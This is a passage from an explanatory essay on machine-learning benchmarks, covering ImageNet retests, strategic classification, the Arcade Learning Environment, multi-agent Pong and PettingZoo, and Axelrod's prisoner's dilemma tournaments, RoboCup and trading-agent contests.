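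Koch stressed that the study measured a risk and did not show that concentration had distorted research. The study also did not count how many tests involved interacting agents. But it suggests why publishing a new kind of benchmark may change little. If careers depend on recognised datasets, a researcher who builds a test with two agents must also persuade others to use it.

### A second test set

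By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models on the same ImageNet pictures for most of a decade, so perhaps the falling error rates showed mainly that people had learned the quirks of those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and a similar period, and with Mechanical Turk workers who got the same instructions. They chose 10,000 pictures and ran existing models on them. The table gives the share of pictures that some of these models named correctly with one guess:

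| Model | Original pictures | New pictures | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. With this many pictures, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

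If overtuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had had more time to fit them to the old pictures. They actually lost slightly less. Across all the models, the relation was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A ten-point gain in accuracy on the old pictures came with a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

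This is good evidence that the decade's progress was real. It gives much less reason to trust any single score, including the scores on which claims of "human level" performance depend, because carefully repeating the same procedure changed the best model's score by more than ten points.

Hardt argues from results like these that a benchmark's rankings are more trustworthy than its scores. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he adds that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, though CIFAR-10 has only ten categories. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main network designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A laboratory could therefore use ImageNet to choose between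 two designs, even if the scores themselves were unreliable.

### The critics and Hardt's reply

Raji and colleagues compare ImageNet to a museum in the 1974 children's book that gave their paper its title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Li once described ImageNet as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but its categories came from a dictionary project with other purposes, and the contest had 120 breeds of dog. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. The objects also tend to be in the middle of the frame, where they often aren't in ordinary life.

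They would keep benchmarks for specific practical tasks and study broad abilities with other methods, such as examining a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time. One of their objections to language tests is relevant to the missing second agent. Understanding language includes working out what the other speaker has in mind, and they argue that text-only tests such as GLUE, a 2018 collection of English tasks, cannot thoroughly test this.

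Hanna, Denton and colleagues focus on how ImageNet came about. ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, including insulting words for people. A website that applied ImageNet's labels to visitors' photographs described one journalist with an ethnic slur. ImageNet's creators removed such labels, but similar ones remained in other datasets. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), by the same group, treats datasets as infrastructure and examines what values their makers built into them.

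*Lines of Sight* opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in 2018 while walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Hanna and colleagues argue that test data with few such pedestrians would not have revealed the problem. This is plausible, but they do not know which tests Uber relied on, and ImageNet was not built to test driving. The case shows more clearly that a driver has to predict where people will go as well as identify what is on the road.

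Hardt lists many of the critics' objections, including narrow goals, bias and poorly paid labelling work, and concedes that "all of this is true." He argues that benchmarks nevertheless drove real progress, and that stable rankings help explain how. This answers the suspicion that researchers were only fitting their models to one set of pictures, but not the complaint that they chose the wrong tasks, because the ranking of models on a task can be stable even if few people need that task done.

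### Applicants who know the rule

All of these rankings compare models on pictures that stay the same whichever model is tested. This is fine for naming dog breeds, but people often have a stake in how a model classifies them. Performative prediction is prediction that changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Strategic classification is a narrower case in which people deliberately change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Hardt and his coauthors introduced strategic classification in a 2016 paper and performative prediction in a 2020 paper.

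The formal difference from an ordinary test is small. In performative prediction the distribution D that supplies the examples z depends on the model in use, which we can call θ:

ordinary error = E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from D

performative error = E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and E is the average. An old dataset is a sample from D, collected before anyone could respond to the new model.

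Suppose a bank has ten applicants with savings scores of 1 to 10, and those with 6 or more would repay a loan. The bank lends to everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Once applicants know the cut-off, each can raise their score by up to two points, perhaps by borrowing from a relative for a day, and will do so if it gets them the loan. Raising their score this way does not make them more likely to repay.

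| Cut-off | Correct decisions on the old records | Correct decisions once applicants react |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 7 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With a cut-off of 6, the applicants whose true scores are 4 and 5 raise them to 6, and the bank wrongly lends to both. With a cut-off of 8, the applicants with 6 and 7 can reach it and those below cannot, so every decision is right. Testing the three rules on the old records ranks them in the reverse of the correct order. Testing them on a second set of old records, collected as carefully as Recht and colleagues collected their pictures, would give the same wrong ranking.

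Collecting fresh data helps only partly. If the bank starts with a cut-off of 6 and later learns who would have repaid, 7 fits the new records best. The bank switches to 7, the applicants adjust again, and the next records show no better cut-off. The bank has reached what researchers call a performatively stable point, where the rule is the best one for the data it produces. It will never discover from those records that 8 would have been better. A cut-off of 8 also does harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because two people who would have repaid now have to inflate their scores to get a loan.

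The bank and the applicants are playing a mixed-motive game. Both gain from a loan that the applicant will repay, but an applicant who would default gains at the bank's expense. To test the bank's rule properly, a researcher would need real applicants or a believable model of how they would respond to it. Recruiting applicants takes time and money, and the model may be wrong. A file of old records is free to copy, and everyone who tests the same rule on it gets the same result.

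### After ImageNet

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning entry's error rate was so low that there was little left to measure. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) surveys a later change in computer vision, where tests of reasoning about a picture have largely replaced tests of naming an object. Training also changed, as language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. This needs no human labels, so developers could train them on much of the web. Benchmarks that combine many tasks then replaced ImageNet as the field's main tests. Most of their questions, like ImageNet's photographs, stay the same whatever the model answers.

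## Atari games with one player

Researchers can't test an agent on a fixed set of photographs, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done. They held reinforcement learning competitions from 2004 to 2009, but mostly on tasks they had designed themselves. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) proposed using games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, instead. The console had over 500 games of many kinds, which people had found interesting and challenging. The makers of those games knew nothing about the methods that would later play them, so they could not have designed them to favour one.

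### Screen in, joystick out

The Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, is free software that runs on top of Stella, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. At each step the agent receives the current screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It then chooses one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not. The reward is usually the change in the score, so a shot that raises the score from 200 to 210 earns a reward of 10. Stella can run a hundred times as fast as the real console, so it can simulate a week of play in under two hours.

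Bellemare and colleagues started with the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept a game if it had its own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, if ALE could run it, and if it was not a prototype or adult-themed. That left 123, from which they drew 50 at random as a test set. They tuned their methods on five training games, including Space Invaders, and used the 50 only for the final evaluation, to check whether the methods also worked on games they had not been tuned on. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games and much worse on the unseen ones.

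The single-player condition excluded Combat, a duel between tanks or planes. *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Terry, Black and Santos, 2020) points out that Warlords and Maze Craze could not have been included either, since all three games need at least two players. It isn't clear how many games the condition excluded, because Bellemare and colleagues give one figure for all their filters together, and many of the 258 rejected games may have lacked a Wikipedia page.

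### The console's paddle

Games with both a two-player and a single-player mode could stay. In Pong, for example, two paddles bat a ball across the screen, a player scores when the other misses, and the first to reach 21 wins. In single-player mode, the console moves the second paddle.

That paddle is a second agent with a fixed policy π₂, so the averaging that turns a Markov game into a Markov decision process applies to it. The case is especially simple because the original ALE had no randomness, and the same actions from the start always led to the same game. The sum over the opponent's possible actions shrinks to one term:

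T′(s, a₁, s′) = T(s, a₁, π₂(s), s′)

Here π₂(s) is the one move the console makes in state s. A learning method treats the rival paddle as part of the environment, like the ball and the walls.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested methods that plan ahead by saving the game, trying out moves and restoring it. Trying a move this way shows exactly how the opponent will respond to it. In Boxing, where a person who had never played Atari games averaged −2, both planning methods scored 100. The best learning method, which could not try moves in advance, scored 44.

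A fixed opponent also doesn't respond to stalling, so an agent in Tennis can avoid losing any points by never serving. In Tennis and two other games, doing nothing worked better than all the learning methods that Bellemare and colleagues tried.

A Pong score of 21 means that the agent beat one program 21–0. The agent may have learned to play well in general or to exploit that program's habits. Littman's soccer experiments had shown that a high win rate against one familiar opponent can be poor evidence of general skill.

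### What counts as human level

The benchmark became famous through the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which the company Google DeepMind presented in its best-known form in 2015. DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. It improves the estimate by moving it towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all next actions a′

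Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and γ is the discount factor. DQN also stores past steps and trains on them again. It converts every reward to −1, 0 or 1, because scores change by single points in some games and by thousands in others.

The same algorithm learned very different games from the screen and the score. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, call DQN the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large number of Atari games. Researchers usually measure this with the human-normalised score:

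normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score of an agent that picks its actions at random, so random play counts as 0% and the human average as 100%. In Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, random play gets −20.7 and the human average is 14.6. Agent57, a later DeepMind system, got 20.67:

(20.67 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 41.37 / 35.3 = 117%

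The table compares Agent57 with MuZero, another DeepMind system, on five games. The last two columns give the normalised scores.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent57 | MuZero | Agent57, normalised | MuZero, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 117% | 118% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 307% | 154% |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 300,510 | 4,549,994 | 1,812% | 27,469% |
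| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 2,624 | 0.4 | 221% | 0% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | −29,968 | 101% | −101% |

Agent57 was the first system to beat the human score on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. MuZero beat it on only 51 but had a higher average, 5,662% against Agent57's 4,766%, where 100% is the human score. This was possible because games such as Beam Rider allow scores far above the human one, whereas a perfect Pong player can reach only 118%.

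MuZero scored exactly 0 in Tennis, which is also the score an agent gets by never serving. The table doesn't show how MuZero got its score, but under the formula, any agent that never served would score 154% of human level.

The human scores are uncertain too. The beginner in the 2012 tests averaged 156 points in Seaquest, a submarine game, while the human average in the Agent57 paper is 42,055. The 2012 games stopped after five minutes, which may explain part of the difference. In a later rerun, DQN scored 1,486, which is about 1,600% of human level by the beginner's score and about 3% by the Agent57 paper's average.

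Agent57 succeeded on the last few games because of two changes in how it explored and planned. It trained 32 related policies, some of which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it learned during training which policies suited each game. The policies also had different discount factors (γ). In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the game, long after the mistake. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no weight, but with γ = 0.9999 it keeps about 90% of its value.

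Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed, to pass the human score in Skiing. A later agent, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored 217,587 in Asteroids after 200 million frames. That was about twice Agent57's score after 90 billion frames, but the later agent did much worse than Agent57 in Alien.

### Memorised games and lucky choices

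In the original ALE, the same moves always produced the same game, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a method they named the Brute. It records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN.

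The remedy was "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, the same as random play, while DQN's barely changed. In games like Pong, an opponent that varied its play would also have disrupted a memorised sequence.

Machado and colleagues also found that papers were comparing scores from different tests. Some researchers ended a training game when the agent lost one life, and others when it had lost all of them. Some tuned their methods on all the games instead of keeping training games separate from test games. Many reported the best policy found during training, which hides unstable learning. DQN's original results came from a single training run. When Machado and colleagues ran it five times on 60 games, it did no better overall than an older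 learning method with hand-designed features, and each method won on the same number of games.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, dealt with the problem of drawing conclusions from a few runs. One of their tools is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Take eight normalised scores:

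0%, 0%, 100%, 110%, 120%, 150%, 300%, 27,000%

The ordinary mean is about 3,470%, and nearly all of it comes from one score. The interquartile mean, which leaves out that score, is 120%. It also leaves out the two zeros, so it would barely reflect Agent57's main achievement, which was to stop failing on the hardest games.

A stratified bootstrap shows how much the overall score depends on luck. If each game has three runs, a program draws three at random from those three, allowing repeats, and does this separately for each game. It then recalculates the overall score. After 50,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true score. The method works better for a whole set of games than for a single game, which needs many more runs.

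Running each game more times does not settle which games to use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tasks that a community has adopted. They compared seven methods that learned from recorded play of 46 Atari games, ranking the methods on each game and by their median score over all the games. The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was about 0.49. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The ranking on a typical game therefore agreed with the overall ranking on about 16 of the 21 pairs. Atari rankings are clearly less stable than those of the image classifiers in Hardt's examples, which kept much the same order from one dataset to another.

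Researchers adopted some of these recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap ranges. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) also uses the bootstrap, though with only three runs per game. In 2020, Agent57's developers still left sticky actions off and reported the highest average score reached during training.

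The 2017 version of ALE let researchers choose among a game's modes, but still only the single-player ones. The five open research problems that Machado and colleagues listed included exploration and the transfer of skills between games, but not learning alongside other agents.

### One action in, one reward out

OpenAI, then a new research company, built the same restriction into a tool for the whole field. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a common interface for many kinds of environment, from Atari games to simulated robots. A program calls a function named "step" with one action, and the function returns an observation, a reward, a signal showing whether the episode has ended, and debugging information. A researcher could therefore write a learning method once and try it on every environment in the collection.

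Gym's interface supported only one agent. Gym included the board game Go, but an existing program, Pachi, always played the opponent. Brockman and colleagues listed multi-agent tasks first among future directions, writing that it would be "interesting to eventually include" them. Six years later, *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) described multi-agent support as "still pending".

Gym also had public scoreboards, which Brockman and colleagues hoped would encourage people to share code more than to compete. They recognised that an environment everyone can download has no hidden test set, so they instead asked users for a write-up and source code so that others could judge whether a method had been tuned too closely to the task.

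### Two learners play Pong

By then a group at the University of Tartu in Estonia had put two learning agents into an Atari game, in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015). The group started from DeepMind's published code for DQN, which could send only one player's actions to the game. They had to change it to send two actions and return two rewards. Both players could use the same screen, so the observations needed no change.

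"Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning" used Pong because both players act at once and a deep Q-network (DQN) could already play it well. A separate DQN controlled each paddle, and the two networks trained for 12.5 million steps. Each received information about the other only through the screen.

Tampuu and colleagues then varied one number in the rewards, the payment ρ for scoring a point:

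| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Left player's reward** | ρ | −1 |
| **Right player's reward** | −1 | ρ |

With ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. With ρ = −1 it is a shared-reward game, because both players lose a point whenever either misses the ball. Values in between give mixed-motive games, because both players benefit from keeping the ball in play, but each would rather the other miss than miss themselves.

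After training, each pair played ten games for every value of ρ. The averages were:

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
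| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and often sent the ball off the walls at an angle. The fully cooperative agents hit it straight across, which made it easier to return. In some rallies, both moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth there, apparently without end. This didn't happen in every rally, so the number of hits varied widely (654.7 ± 543).

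The player who has just scored must press "fire" to restart the game. During these tests 1% of actions were random, and "fire" was one of four possible actions, so an agent that never chose to serve would do so by accident about once in 400 frames. Agents with ρ at or below zero served at roughly this rate, because they had learned that a point could bring them a penalty but never a reward.

Play changed unevenly from competition to cooperation. Rallies became shorter as ρ fell from 0.5 to 0, and they became extremely long only between −0.5 and −0.75. For any ρ below 1, two equally good players would both do best never to serve, because each would win half the points and expect a reward of (ρ − 1)/2 per point, or −0.25 when ρ is 0.5. The agents served anyway whenever ρ was positive. Tampuu and colleagues suggest this was likely because the agents overestimated their rewards. Even in the zero-sum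 game, where equal players should expect about 0, both networks predicted around 0.5 in most situations. The researchers thought more accurate estimates might bring cooperation at higher values of ρ.

Each agent in these tests played only with its training partner. Settling on the top edge of the screen may have been a convention, like driving on the left, and another pair might have settled on the bottom edge. The ten games show how much play varied for one trained pair, but not how much it would vary across repeated training runs.

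The experiment still showed how much a single-player test had left out. With the same screen, controls and learning algorithm, the agents either tried to beat each other or kept the ball in play together, depending on one entry in a reward table. A test against the console's paddle could not have shown this, because that paddle had no reward to change.

### Eighteen cartridges

Five years later, Terry, Black and Santos made this kind of test available to everyone. Their extension of ALE covers 18 cartridges, several of which contain more than one distinct game, for a total of 24 games. Fourteen of the cartridges were already in ALE, where agents had been playing them alone. The other four were Combat, Warlords, Maze Craze and Joust. A program now sends the game one action per player and gets back one reward per player.

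In Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers, a player could hold up the game indefinitely by doing nothing, so Terry and colleagues added a rule that anyone who stalled for several hundred frames would lose.

The researchers trained agents on every game by self-play, using a faster version of DQN, and tested each one against an opponent that moved at random. They chose an opponent the agents hadn't trained against to see whether skills learned in self-play would carry over. For comparison, they had a random agent play the same opponent. In Boxing, the trained agent learned to back away from punches and to push its opponent against the wall. In Joust and Wizard of Wor, the trained agents did significantly worse than the random agent.

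Both of these are mixed-motive games. Two players score by destroying waves of computer-controlled enemies, which they can do together, or by destroying each other. Terry and colleagues suggest that self-play taught the agents to guard against each other, so both played cautiously and collected little reward. A random opponent is much less dangerous, and caution against it wastes time. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and another learning method might have avoided the problem. They report no such failure in Mario Bros and Space Invaders, which also have mixed motives.

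### Software for several players

The extension reached most researchers through PettingZoo, a library that provides a standard interface for environments with several agents, as Gym does for those with one. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) reported in *PettingZoo* that by May 2021, 669 software packages depended on Gym, while only five multi-agent learning libraries had many users. They blamed much of the gap on the earlier lack of a standard multi-agent interface, which forced researchers to rewrite code for each new environment.

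The obvious solution is to have all agents act at once, as in a Markov game, but a computer usually carries out actions one after another. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to enter the same empty square, and the program moves Alice first. By the time it carries out Bob's move, the square is full. If the program listed Bob before Alice, he would get in instead.

Terry and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in the code for Cleanup, a popular game in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. Nobody had noticed it for years. An agent's cleaning beam stops at the first dirty tile. In one arrangement, the first agent to fire cleaned a near tile, so the second agent's beam could pass over it and clean the tile behind. When the agents' numbers were swapped, the agent that could have reached the far tile fired first and its beam stopped at the near tile, so the far tile stayed dirty.

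Another popular environment has eight pursuers trying to surround 30 evaders that move at random. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, before checking for captures, so an evader could escape after being surrounded. When Terry and colleagues removed this element of luck from the rewards, one learning method earned 22% more reward on average and another 16% more.

PettingZoo avoids such problems by having agents act in turn, each with an up-to-date observation. An agent's reward may depend on what the others do next, so the library waits until that agent's next turn to report the total. Terry and colleagues proved that this model can represent any game in which agents act simultaneously, and that any game in this model can be represented as a simultaneous one. The library came with 63 environments, including the multiplayer Atari games.

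### Why nobody invited the second player

The evidence suggests that researchers chose single-player games more for convenience than on principle. Bellemare and colleagues listed a single-player mode as one of several practical conditions, along with whether their software could run the game. Brockman and colleagues wanted multi-agent tasks but postponed them. The Tartu group got two players working by changing how the code passed actions and rewards, and most of the cartridges in the 2020 extension were already in ALE.

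A researcher could still have defended studying one agent before several. Until 2020, no single system could match the human score on every single-player game in the Atari benchmark, and adding a second learner would have made those failures harder to diagnose. This defence weakened once Agent57 passed the human score on all 57 games.

By then, a lack of software was no longer the main reason the second player was missing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, 2023) describes PettingZoo as widely used, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes its tasks. But PettingZoo remains a separate library from Gymnasium, a newer standard interface described in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who work on single-agent methods don't need to install PettingZoo.

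Scoring is a harder problem. Anyone with a new method for single-player Pong can run it against the console and compare the result with DQN's published score. In two-player Pong, a published score means little unless the same opponent is available to play against. Terry, Black and Santos note that comparing agents in such games requires a match or a tournament, so someone has to collect the agents and run it. The future work planned in *PettingZoo* includes a service where different researchers' agents could play each other.

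## Axelrod's tournaments, robot soccer and trading agents

Researchers in other fields were running contests between programs long before anybody planned a tournament for Atari agents. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. He hoped to find out how people should act when both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to.

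In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod used these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But two defectors get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, which gives both a reason to cooperate.

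Axelrod received 14 programs and added one called Random, which cooperates half the time. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. Its final score was the average over its 15 matches. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200.

The winner was Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever its opponent did last. It can never outscore its opponent in a match. Against the program that came second, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, it lost 595 to 600, which fits an opponent that cooperates for 198 moves and defects on the last two:

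Tit for Tat: 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595

Tideman and Chieruzzi: 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600

Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four qualities. It was "nice" (never the first to defect), it retaliated at once, it forgave after one retaliation, and other players could easily work out what it was doing.

### Who enters decides who wins

The top eight programs were all nice in Axelrod's sense, though two of them defected at the end. They therefore scored about 600 points against each other, and their order depended on how they did against the other seven. Axelrod called two of those seven kingmakers because they affected the ranking so much. One, by Leslie Downing, estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection. It initially assumed that its own moves made no difference, so it opened with two defections. Tit for Tat's replies led Downing's program to start cooperating, and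 Tit for Tat scored 597 points in the match. Nydegger's program, which finished third overall, scored only 158 against Downing's. Against the other kingmaker, by Graaskamp, Tit for Tat scored 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 310.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, by Amnon (not Anatol) Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), reprints the score of every match. Anyone can therefore work out the result without a kingmaker by subtracting the points each program earned against it and averaging the rest. Without Graaskamp's program, for example, Tit for Tat's average is (7,568 − 597) / 14 = 497.9.

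| Program | All 15 | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | **504.5** | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | **514.1** | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 | **509.3** | **515.2** |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |

Removing one entry can change the winner. Without either kingmaker, Tit for Tat comes eighth out of 13, even though the remaining programs play exactly as before.

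Adding an entry could also have changed the winner. Axelrod had sent prospective contestants a sample program that defected only after its opponent had defected twice in a row. It would have won the first tournament, but nobody entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it finished 24th. By then some contestants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, defected on every other move unless its opponent retaliated. The sample program never did, because Tester never defected twice in a row against it.

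Rapoport and colleagues also split the 15 programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30% of these contests and Tit for Tat won 11%. Ranking the programs by matches won, as most sports do, put Tit for Tat last.

Their point about the format is good, but counting wins seems a poor way to judge this game. In one match, a program called Joss beat Tit for Tat by 241 to 236, though it could have had 600 points by cooperating. Joss played like Tit for Tat but occasionally defected without provocation. Its first such defection set off alternating retaliation, and after its second, on move 25, both programs defected for the rest of the match.

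### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod sent everyone who entered the second tournament a detailed analysis of the first. He received 62 programs from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat, and it won again. Axelrod did not tell contestants how long the matches would be, to stop programs from defecting just before the end.

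Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again. They could not do this for the first tournament, because its code no longer exists. They also had to reconstruct some of the second tournament's rules. Each pair of programs had played five matches, but Axelrod's report gave only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. These add up to 599, and the average over all five was 151, so the fifth must have been 5 × 151 − 599 = 156 moves.

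Some programs made random choices, and Axelrod's random numbers had not survived, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, which had come third in the original, won 31%. With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. Danny Champion's program fell from second place to 12th. The researchers had corrected its code, which did not reset a counter between matches, but they could not tell whether this fault had affected the original result.

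They then added newcomers from a modern library of prisoner's dilemma strategies, trying every combination of up to four. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, and 72%, 61% and 75% of those with two, three and four. This supports Axelrod, since his result did not depend on excluding newcomers. But the original programs were still the great majority of the field. They cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many contestants had designed them to cooperate with programs like Tit for Tat.

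Tit for Tat did much worse in a more varied field. When Knight and colleagues entered all 209 newcomers, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place. The winner had been trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many variants and alters them. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper and colleagues, 2017) describes another tournament, with 176 strategies, that Tit for Tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

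The ranking also changed when the reproduction reversed 1% of moves at random. Average cooperation fell to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. Borufsen had included ways to escape cycles of retaliation, which were of little use when no program defected by mistake.

### Robots on a soccer field

Axelrod's players had two moves and unlimited time to choose between them. In 1992 Alan Mackworth, David Poole's co-author on the AI textbook, suggested a much harder game, soccer between robots. A Japanese group that included Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano launched a competition in June 1993 and called it the Robot J-League, after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month, so many foreign researchers had asked to join that the group renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup.

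An existing robot competition, run by the American AI association, suited a single heavy, slow-moving robot. In *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues (1997) proposed soccer because it needed a team of fast-moving robots that had to work together as the situation changed. They also supplied a simulator for researchers who had no robots. The organisers' long-term goal is for humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup winners under the official rules by mid-century.

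The first official tournament took place in Nagoya in 1997. Ten teams entered real robots and 29 entered the simulation league, according to *RoboCup-97*. A team from Humboldt University in Berlin won the simulation league, Carnegie Mellon won with small robots, and the University of Southern California and Osaka University were both champions with middle-sized ones.

The organisers also gave awards for research. *RoboCup-2000* describes how, by 2000, these went to the work with the most potential to advance its field. This was sensible because a championship shows that one complete team beat the others, but not which of its parts was responsible.

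In the simulation league, each player has ten teammates and 11 opponents, all acting independently. It must decide ten times a second where to run or kick, with incomplete information. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who wrote a book on his own soccer team, found that players could learn individual skills and teamwork under these conditions. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) describes that learning as fairly limited in scope. His players learned how to pass and where to pass against particular opponents. Learning everything at once was not feasible, so a main difficulty was choosing which parts of the game to learn.

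### Programs that bid against each other

Researchers at the University of Michigan started the Trading Agent Competition in 2000. In its original game, eight programs acted as travel agents. Each had eight clients with their own preferred dates, hotels and entertainment, and put together their trips by buying flights, bidding for hotel rooms and trading entertainment tickets. A program's score was the value of the trips to its clients minus what it had spent. The program with the highest average score over many games won.

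A good bid for a hotel room depended on what the other seven programs would bid. Stone and several colleagues built an entrant that learned from earlier games to predict prices. But the prices in those games came from the bids of the programs then playing, so the predictions could be wrong against different programs. The bank that tested its lending rule on old records had the same problem.

To repeat a result from any of these contests, a researcher needs the losing entrants as well as the winner. Anyone can copy the MNIST file, but repeating the 1997 simulation league would take the software of all 29 teams, and repeating the real-robot league would take their robots in working order. Axelrod's first set of programs is gone, although his contests should have been the easiest to preserve, since Tit for Tat needs only a few lines of code. Knight and colleagues point out that later researchers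 often published only fragments or incomplete descriptions of their strategies. Many then tested new strategies against small and unrepresentative sets of opponents.

### A conference of their own

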